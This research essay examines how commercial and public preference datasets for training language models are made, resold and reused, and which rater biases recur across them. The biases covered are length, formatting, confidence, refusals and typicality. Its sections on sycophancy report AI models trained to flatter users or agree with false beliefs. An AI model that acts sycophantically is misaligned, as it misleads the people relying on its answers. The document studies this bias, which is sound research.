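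Labs can also pay to keep data exclusive. According to Dagher, RL environments with exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as those without. Vendors may therefore expect to sell a typical non-exclusive environment to about four or five buyers, since they would want an exclusive sale to bring in at least as much as selling to everyone would. This is only a guess, because the exclusive price may also include what a lab will pay to keep the environment from a rival.

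Low margins make resale attractive. Suppose a vendor pays experts $2 million to write a dataset and sells it for $3 million, which leaves a gross margin of 33%. Selling a second copy for $1 million would raise the overall margin to 50%, because the vendor doesn't have to pay the experts again.

Reports differ on what vendors resell. Roko's Basilisk describes vendors developing their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then using them to make a standard package for several buyers. Elsewhere it says that a vendor builds a dataset for one lab and then resells it. Buyers of a resold dataset share every example, including the raters' mistakes, while buyers of standard packages share a method, and the mistakes may differ from one product to another. ChinaTalk allows for both, saying that vendors may adapt or reuse environments.

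Even a small shared product could noticeably change a model, as Laubrock's 2,000 labelled judgements did. In a guide from September 2026, Mercor described training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks that Mercor's specialists prepared. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor chose the example to advertise its services, and the result concerns skill rather than bias.

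A test that changes the vendor but keeps the prompts and instructions fixed would need to be paired with one that keeps the vendor but changes the instructions. If annotators' choices changed more with the instructions than with the vendor, sharing a vendor would matter little. Labs and vendors could easily run both tests, but outsiders can't because they lack access to the data. Published reporting is much better evidence of which labs bought from which vendors than of what data they received.

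### Raters who use chatbots

Some of what looks like a worker's judgement may come from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine-written text. The study was small and chatbots can do this task quickly, so the figure may be much lower among lawyers whom a vendor interviews and monitors.

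Monitoring software makes it riskier to paste in a chatbot's answer, but it can't easily catch someone who reads one off a phone. Choices are even harder to police than written answers, because a worker who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks the one it picks leaves no text for a detector to examine.

If workers at Surge and Mercor consult the same chatbot, its preferences can enter both vendors' data. Two labs using different vendors would then appear to have found the same human preferences in independent groups of people, when they had found the chatbot's preferences. Changing vendors wouldn't help. A lab would instead need to check some of the work under supervision, or compare its raters' choices with those of popular chatbots.

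Vendors also openly use language models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, according to Dagher, and Mercor spends more on tokens than on its employees, excluding contractors, who cost it far more. So a lab buying "human data" may get a fair amount of machine judgement with it.

### Labs that hire their own raters

A lab can avoid vendors by recruiting people itself. xAI built a large in-house team of "AI tutors", then laid off about 500 of them in September 2025 and said it would hire more specialists instead, according to Business Insider. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers to teach its models financial modelling. If Lambert is right, Chinese labs also make much of their own training data, though researchers and students may do the work rather than paid raters.

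A lab that recruits directly controls pay, deadlines and review, which should remove habits that come from a vendor's management but has less effect on habits that people bring with them. A former banker who writes financial models for OpenAI trained at the same few banks as the bankers who build simulated firms for Mercor, and may share their ideas about what a good spreadsheet looks like.

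## Which public preference datasets are reused, and where?

Companies and universities have published preference datasets that anyone can download, so a developer can train on judgments from a vendor's raters without buying anything from the vendor. NVIDIA and Amazon have used these datasets for recent models, and most of the best-known public reward models were trained on data from a few of them. The leading labs rely mainly on private data, and outsiders don't know how much those labs still use the public datasets.

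### The main datasets

The last column lists models that developers released for use, not models trained for experiments.

| Dataset and maker | Year | Size | Who judged | Who wrote the answers | Released models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | About 168,000 pairs | Crowd workers | An early Claude model | Rufus-Air (prompts only) |
| UltraFeedback (Tsinghua University and others) | 2023 | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | 17 models, including GPT-4 | Zephyr-7B-β |
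| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | 2024 | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 paid raters | Mostly NVIDIA models | Nemotron-Cascade |
| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 paid raters | 17 models | Nemotron-Cascade, Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
| Arena human preference (Chatbot Arena) | 2025 | About 140,000 votes in one release | Volunteers | Chatbots on the site | Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
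| Skywork-80K (Skywork AI) | 2024 | 81,973 pairs | Mostly a reward model | Mostly Llama models | Rufus-Air, through a later reward model |
| Tülu 3 mixture (Ai2) | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs for the 8B model | GPT-4o | Many models, including Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 |
| MultiPref (Ai2) | 2024 | About 10,000 pairs | Four raters per pair | Several models | None known |
| PRISM (University of Oxford and others) | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 paid participants | 21 models | None known |

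The same dataset can be reused in versions of different sizes. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which make six possible pairs per prompt, or 340,025 pairs in total without ties. Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B-β, an early open chat model, on a version with one pair per prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), that version pairs the top-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. It has about 61,000 training pairs.

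The choice of answers also limits what a dataset can teach. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters can express a preference only about features that differ between the two answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differ in tone or in whether they engage with a controversial question. HH-RLHF's answers came from an early Claude model with 52 billion parameters, according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets can also give a model contradictory signals, for example about when to refuse a request.

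NVIDIA got most of its judgements from Scale AI. Scale supplied about 200 American raters for the first HelpSteer (2023) and about 1,000 for HelpSteer2. It also supplied the raters for all of HelpSteer3 except the multilingual part, which went to a company called Translated. Scale turned down ByteDance as a customer in 2024, but another Chinese company, Skywork AI, got the judgements of Scale's raters for free that year by including HelpSteer2 in its own collection.

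HelpSteer3 also allows a rough comparison of two vendors. Scale's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to judge more decisively, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The first explanation doesn't fit HelpSteer2, where Scale's raters also made choices that clustered near a tie, so the vendor alone evidently doesn't determine how decisively its raters judge.

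### A dataset with one rater

GPT-4 scored every answer in the UltraFeedback dataset. It read the four answers to each prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used a model because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four.

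The difference from human labels is that one rater's peculiarities never average out. Suppose each rater has a personal leaning towards long answers, and these leanings have a standard deviation of s around the average for all raters. If n raters judge independently and do equal shares of the work, the standard deviation of their average leaning is

> s / √n

If raters' individual biases are independent and have standard deviation s, the average bias of 1,000 raters, as in HelpSteer2, has a standard deviation of about s/32. With one rater it is s, however many answers that rater judges. GPT-4 is the only rater in UltraFeedback, so its quirks affect all of the dataset, and anyone who trains on it risks picking them up. Human labels can be biased too, because averaging doesn't remove a preference that most people share.

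GPT-4 likely favors its own answers, which Wang and colleagues describe as a known bias. It was among the 17 models that wrote answers for UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues picked four of these models at random for each prompt, so GPT-4 should have judged its own work on about 24% of prompts (4/17).

Human datasets can also show where people disagree, which UltraFeedback cannot do because GPT-4 is its only rater. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that raters disagreed on which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, mostly because of differences in taste rather than mistakes.

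However, quality control removes some of this variety from human data. NVIDIA and Scale excluded about half of the annotations for HelpSteer2, including those from raters who consistently disagreed with others. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels became more reliable, but probably also closer to what a single typical rater would have chosen.

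### From GPT-4's scores to Rufus-Air

The longest documented line of reuse ends at Amazon's model:

> UltraFeedback and other datasets → ArmoRM → Skywork-80K → Skywork-Reward-V2 → Rufus-Air

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model trained to predict separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. About 240,000 of its roughly 585,000 rated examples came from UltraFeedback. The researchers found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a penalty to cancel the effect. This correction could have weakened a bias in UltraFeedback at the first step of reuse.

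ArmoRM was then used to label new preference data. Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers in the Magpie datasets. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became a preference pair. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) combined selected Magpie pairs with HelpSteer2 and two other public datasets to make Skywork-80K. ArmoRM had labeled 73% of the pairs in Skywork-80K, people 17% and GPT-4 10%.

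Skywork's researchers noticed that ArmoRM often scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers above those of 70-billion-parameter versions. They suspected a rating bias and lowered the smaller model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep. The adjustment didn't change which answer in each pair counted as better, so any bias in those judgements remained.

A year later, Skywork AI used Skywork-80K as the starting point for a much larger collection. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how it grew:

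1. A team of fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs against written guidelines, with search engines and chatbots to help them.
2. Language models from several companies labelled similar pairs, using the annotators' decisions as examples.
3. The developers trained a reward model on the results, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and repeated the process.
4. Reward models and language models then filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help.

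The collection contains 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources, and Skywork AI trained its standard models on 26 million of them. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2%. One of the standard models supplied the rewards in Rufus-Air's RLHF stage.

This lineage doesn't show how much GPT-4's preferences still shape the final training set. Skywork-80K is only about 0.3% of the size of that set, and people rechecked its labels. But the early data trained the reward models that helped select later data. In the automatic stage, the developers kept a pair's old label without a new judgement if their reward model was already confident about it. A preference in the early data could therefore have influenced far more than 0.3% of the labels.

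### NVIDIA's reuse, and use in experiments

NVIDIA's chain of reuse is shorter and relies more on human judgments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and a commercially usable subset of the Arena votes. Given two answers, the model reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then scores and ranks them. Its training gave higher rewards for scores and rankings closer to those in the data.

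*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 preference pairs drawn from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and from in-house data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same three sources, and its reward model was trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Most of this is NVIDIA reusing data that it had paid for. NVIDIA collected new preference data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, so it didn't consider its existing data sufficient.

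Many other uses are academic. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports experiments with HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It uses HH-RLHF despite citing earlier findings that the dataset is comparatively noisy. Researchers have good reason to reuse old datasets, since it lets them compare their results with earlier ones. A dataset's popularity in papers is therefore poor evidence that it affects the models people use.

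OpenAI bans training competing models on its output, which creates a legal risk for any company that trains on UltraFeedback. NVIDIA avoided this risk with HelpSteer2 by hiring human annotators, and it also removed ChatGPT's replies from the conversations it took prompts from.

### Ten reward models, one family

Reward models from different developers can seem independent even when they were trained on much of the same data. *RLHF Workflow* introduced a popular mixture of eight public datasets, known as Preference 700K. UltraFeedback supplies 43% of its pairs, according to the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). ArmoRM started from a reward model trained on this mixture, and Skywork AI added it to the data for Skywork-Reward-V2. *AdaJudge* (2026) lists GRM-llama3-8B-distill as another public reward model trained on the mixture.

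*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies ten public reward models from five developers. Three are Skywork models, and another six appear to build on Skywork's models or data, judging from the 2025 Skywork paper's account of the field. The tenth, ArmoRM, labelled most of Skywork-80K. The Skywork paper also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data.

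A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

> n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If ten reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. A list of datasets isn't enough to determine the correlation, because training methods and base models also affect it. But a researcher who finds the same bias in all ten models shouldn't count it as ten separate discoveries.

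Some researchers account for the overlap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes a 70-billion-parameter reward model from INF Tech and an 8-billion-parameter one from Skywork AI, and cautions that their training data is related when the two show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues avoided testing Skywork's and NVIDIA's reward models on HelpSteer2 because both had trained on parts of it. HelpSteer2 makes up only 9% of Skywork-80K, though, so the Skywork and NVIDIA models may still have learned quite different preferences.

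Datasets with different judges can also share prompts. ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, supplied over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts, 20,000 of UltraFeedback's, and those for the coding and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3. Training data can overlap with tests too. Skywork AI removed 4,957 pairs from the first version of Skywork-80K because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and models already trained on that version may have inflated RewardBench scores.

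### Do the leading labs use these datasets?

In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on about 1.5 million public preference pairs and 1.4 million of its own, according to Skywork's 2024 paper. A substantial portion of the public data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For Llama 3, Meta reported only a combined total of 10 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling.

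OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say whether they use any public preference data in their current models. It probably plays a small part, because a lab that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its own data doesn't much need 40,000 free pairs. The older sets also compare answers from models that are very weak by current standards. But public data costs almost nothing to add, and a large company may use it even when it has plenty of its own, as Meta did for Llama 2.

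The influence of closed labs' models on public preference datasets is much better documented than the reverse. An early Claude model wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3. The models that labelled pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If a closed lab's model and an open one share a bias, the open model may have learned it from the closed lab's models, even if the two developers have never used the same human raters.

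## Which biases recur among separate groups of raters?

Separate groups of raters tend to favor long, well-formatted and confident answers. They agree less about whether an answer should side with the user, and they have conflicting tastes in refusals, jokes and politeness. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it can't distinguish a bias toward long answers from a preference for better answers that happen to be longer.

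### Finding out what raters reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested 40 traits that might explain raters' choices, such as being more verbose or making more confident statements. For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one that showed the trait more, or marked the trait as irrelevant. The researchers compared these picks with the raters' choices and gave each trait a score, which they call its strength:

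> strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one of the answers. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the same answer. The part in brackets is a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. If every pair differs in the trait, strength is 1 when raters always choose the answer with more of it and −1 when they always choose the other answer. Strength is 0 when the trait doesn't predict their choices.

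For example, one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of 10,000 English-language pairs from Chatbot Arena, and voters chose the more structured answer in about 62% of those pairs. The strength is (2 × 0.62 − 1) × 0.71 ≈ 0.17. The table gives the strength of six traits in three datasets, with the approximate agreement in brackets.

| The answer… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
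|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| is more verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | 0.01 (53%) | −0.01 (48%) |
| agrees more with the user | 0.04 (66%) | 0.00 (52%) | 0.01 (56%) |
| agrees even if the user is wrong | 0.02 (65%) | −0.01 (32%) | 0.00 (46%) |

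A trait can have a low strength because raters don't care about it or because the answers rarely differ in it. Formatting looks about half as important in PRISM as in Arena, but only 20% of PRISM's pairs differed in formatting. In those pairs, PRISM's raters chose the more structured answer more often than Arena's voters did.

Movva and colleagues derived the traits from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then broke these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair. GPT-5 read pairs that showed each feature strongly and described the feature in words. The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to identify the feature in new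 pairs. They then estimated how many percentage points each feature added to an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

They did this for seven datasets: Arena; HH-RLHF; PRISM; the Tülu 3 mixture; Community Alignment, in which one model writes four answers that reflect different values; PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety; and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes. The researchers left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so correctness explains few of the results. But one piece of advice can still be better than another for reasons that the analysis doesn't measure.

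In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that raters objected to irrelevant advice rather than to sustainability itself. When one user asked what to wear to a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such choices might give sustainability a lower score even when the user asks about it.

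### Length and formatting

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of different kinds of rater, because they judged the same 10,000 pairs. Each pair has judgments from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues divided the human judgments into two sets of expert choices and two of non-expert choices, and calculated the strengths separately:

| The answer… | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
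|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts chose the longer answer roughly 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts, and GPT-4-Turbo on even simpler ones. But the differences are small, so a lab that replaced its crowd workers with experts or GPT-4-Turbo would get much the same preference for length.

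These scores don't hold quality constant. If the longer answer was better in two-thirds of the pairs, raters who ignored length would produce the same scores. Gemini's labels can't rule this out, because Gemini is much better at recognizing a long answer than a correct one. Two of the researchers labeled 101 Arena pairs by hand to check its labels. When they and Gemini both saw a difference in verbosity, they agreed on which answer was more verbose 95% of the time, compared with 64% agreement when both saw a difference in factual correctness.

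Raters prefer structured formatting, and not only because formatted answers are often longer. Movva and colleagues found that, with word count held constant, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate in Arena by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing in prose rather than lists lowered the win rate by 48 points. In the Tülu 3 mixture, where GPT-4o chose the preferred answers, leaving out Markdown lowered it by 13 points. Structured formatting and answering the question directly were the only two features that consistently predicted preferences across the datasets.

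Even so, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, and raters differed more on this than on any other feature. A reward model that gives every answer a single score would reflect the majority preference, so users who prefer paragraphs would get lists.

One study did not find that raters favor longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected choices from people and from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found no discernible difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. Alpaca-7B wrote all the answers, none longer than 128 tokens. Raters may favor longer answers only when the difference in length is large, as it can be between answers from different models. Longer answers may also win in other studies because better models tend to write more, in which case comparing answers from a single model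 would remove much of the effect.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a site where the French government collects votes on chatbots' answers. It warns that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference, and that a faster response may win votes whatever it contains. Lambert considers verbosity and formatting easier to detect and reduce in training than sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth.

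### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

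The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the regression hadn't seen, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Raters also favored truthful answers.

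This analysis comes closer to holding quality constant than the strength scores do, because the regression includes truthfulness as a feature. But GPT-4 labeled the truthfulness, so if it missed mistakes in answers that agreed with the user, or marked mistakes that weren't there, the estimate for agreement would be inaccurate too.

Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception stated by a user, five crowd workers without internet access compared an answer that agreed persuasively with one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and used a preference model to pick the best.

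The crowd workers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes. It's more likely that well-written false arguments persuaded them. Raters can reward sycophancy because they enjoy agreement or because they can't tell that the user is wrong. Giving them time and a search engine should help them recognize errors, but might do little to change a preference for agreement.

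The later strength scores only partly replicate the HH-RLHF finding. Agreement with the user scored 0.04 in Arena, 0.01 in PRISM and 0.00 in MultiPref. The answers seldom differed in how much they agreed with the user, but when they did, Arena's voters chose the one that agreed more in about 66% of cases. When that agreement was factually wrong, Arena's voters still chose it about 65% of the time, while MultiPref's raters rejected it about two-thirds of the time.

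One possible explanation is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while MultiPref's raters judge replies to prompts from older datasets, and an answer can't flatter a rater who didn't write the prompt. But PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, and they favored agreement much less than Arena's voters did. Cases of wrong agreement are also rare, at around 2% of pairs in MultiPref and 5% in Arena.

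Lambert says that labs often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters. If that's right, separate vendors could pass on the same bias because no lab told them to look for it.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. The researchers had several models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. In instructions hidden from the raters, they told the models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowd workers recruited through Prolific gave each answer an overall score, another looked for particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the answers were.

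The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. This comparison between perceived and checked errors is the best evidence that tone itself misleads raters.

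Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This figure is weaker evidence, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether raters score an answer highly because it sounds assertive or see it as assertive because it's good.

Part of the reason may be that raters' general impression of an answer affects their other judgments. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them answers to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, even though they were instructed to judge facts without regard to the prompt.

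Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 Prolific participants about the capitals of little-known countries. They showed participants only the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", without the answer. Participants then decided whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure.

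A plain "The answer is" earned nearly as much trust as an expression of certainty, so participants were mostly reacting against hedging. Relying on an answer isn't the same as preferring it in a comparison, but Zhou and colleagues also examined datasets used in post-training and concluded that human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Later work, including *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), has studied the question in languages other than English. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also penalize hedged answers.

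The strength scores support the finding on confidence. Raters in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM chose the more confident answer in 61% to 65% of the relevant pairs, and this rate varied less between the datasets than the rate for any of the other 39 traits.

Confidence is hard to label, however. When Findeis and colleagues used the same method to compare chatbots, Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat slightly less confident than GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it considerably more confident (0.44) based on the same answers. The two judges' verbosity scores never differed by more than 0.10. Two researchers also labeled pairs by hand, and when both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from how Gemini labels confidence.

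Evidence that raters dislike admitted uncertainty is less consistent. The trait scored −0.05 in Arena but was close to zero in MultiPref and PRISM. Movva and colleagues report much larger effects. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 points in PRISM. In Arena, cautious and noncommittal responses lost 21 points.

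These features combine a hesitant tone with a failure to answer. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure" may just want the information, and might be happy with an answer that gives it and says how certain it is. A reward model may not learn this distinction. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid expressing any kind of uncertainty, even when it is warranted.

### Familiar wording

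Raters also seem to prefer familiar text, a preference that *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) named typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the finding as a tendency to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Collecting more choices from the same kind of people doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would learn it too.

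The bias could make a model's answers more alike. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α · ln π₀, where π₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer. The best policy under RLHF multiplies π₀ by exp(reward/β), so for equally good answers

> new probability ∝ π₀^(1 + α/β)

If the starting model gives two such answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α equals β, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. If α is four times β, they become 88% and 12%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of variety to the data as well as the training algorithm. Different labs' models could also converge on the same stock phrases, because base models trained on similar text assign high probability to similar phrases.

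Familiar text may deserve some of the preference raters give it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective. Making a model choose less likely words increases incoherence more than novelty, and quality falls when text is either very predictable or very surprising. Answers matched for correctness can still differ in clarity, so some raters may be rewarding good prose.

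### Tastes that conflict

Raters differ most clearly on refusals. In Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had typically refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the compliant answer. Among HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

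The difference probably has more to do with the raters' situation than with their character. An Arena voter who asks for explicit content and is refused hasn't got what they wanted. A paid rater has no personal interest in the answer and is judging it for a developer who wants a harmless assistant.

Definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit, while definitive opinions lost 8 in PRISM. These results can be reconciled because Reddit's readers were often judging advice, while PRISM asked its participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Answers that declined to give any opinion lost even more in PRISM, 14 points. Its raters liked neutral language and a discussion of several viewpoints, which a model can provide in a confident tone.

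Preferences about tone and stance also vary between groups. Raters favored flippant jokes on Reddit and in Arena but disfavored them in HH-RLHF, and they favored an informal tone in Arena but disfavored it in PRISM. The preference for politeness had a strength of about 0.15 in MultiPref and PRISM but only 0.01 in Arena. Reddit's readers favored answers that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while Community Alignment's raters disfavored them.

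A lab that mixes several of these datasets may cancel out the preferences that conflict and keep the ones that agree. For example, if half the data rewards jokes and half penalizes them equally, but both halves reward lists, a reward model that ignores the context learns to reward lists and learns little about jokes. Two labs with quite different mixtures could therefore end up with the same preference for formatting and directness.

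Much of what raters like also remains unexplained. The features that Movva and colleagues found achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in Arena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's raters may agree or disagree with Arena's voters in other ways that this method doesn't detect.

### Are the groups really independent?

When several groups of raters make the same choices, it matters how much else they have in common. Some of the raters may be the same people. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) lists Upwork and Mechanical Turk as the sources of HH-RLHF's raters, and OpenAI also found labelers for InstructGPT through Upwork. Hosking and Zhou both recruited participants through Prolific. The pools are large, so the overlap may be small, but people who regularly do this work learn the same habits from it.

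The datasets also share material. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF. Except on Reddit, language models wrote the answers, and many of those models came from a few developers. If the better models of 2024 also wrote longer answers with more headings, then every group that compared them would seem to prefer length and headings, even if it cared only about quality.

The answers that raters choose between also affect which biases appear. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers in Community Alignment differed mainly in content, while those in PRISM differed mainly in style and willingness to engage. Two datasets with similar answers could therefore agree partly because their raters had similar options.

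The way raters give their judgments also affects the results. Bansal and colleagues had people score answers separately from 1 to 7 and also choose between them in pairs. The scores and choices implied different results in 58% of comparisons. Ties account for some of this, because a rater may give two answers the same score but still prefer one when forced to choose. In some cases, people scored the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Arena, MultiPref and HH-RLHF all rely on direct comparisons, so they may share distortions that other methods would avoid. One possible distortion is prefix bias, which Lambert describes as the opening words influencing the choice too much.

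Similar working conditions could produce similar mistakes even among unconnected raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features. When each answer has strengths and weaknesses, they may judge by whichever quality stands out. Raters notice length and formatting immediately, but checking a fact takes effort. Hosking and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

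Language models supplied most of the trait labels. Gemini labeled all three datasets in *Feedback Forensics*, GPT-4 labeled HH-RLHF for Sharma and colleagues, and GPT-5 described the features for Movva and colleagues. If Gemini mislabels long answers as confident, raters who prefer long answers will appear to prefer confident ones in all three datasets.

Reddit is the most independent of the sources. Users wrote the comments and other users voted on them for their own reasons, with no vendor or chatbot developer involved. Movva and colleagues used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten votes and twice as many as the loser. Reddit voters also favored direct and definitive answers, so that preference doesn't depend on vendors, instructions or chatbot style.

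The evidence that a bias toward length recurs is nearly as strong. Arena's voters, who are unpaid and work for no vendor, favored longer answers, as did the paid participants in PRISM and all the raters in MultiPref. A lab could therefore get a preference for length from almost any group of people. The preference was weakest in Arena, though, so paid work or the choice of answers may strengthen it.

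### When is length or confidence a fair sign of quality?

A longer answer is better if the extra text contains something the user needs. Gemini also tended to rate verbose, structured and confident answers in Arena as more factually correct, although Findeis and colleagues caution that Gemini's biases may exaggerate the link. MultiPref's experts also preferred longer answers, which is some evidence that the extra text was often useful.

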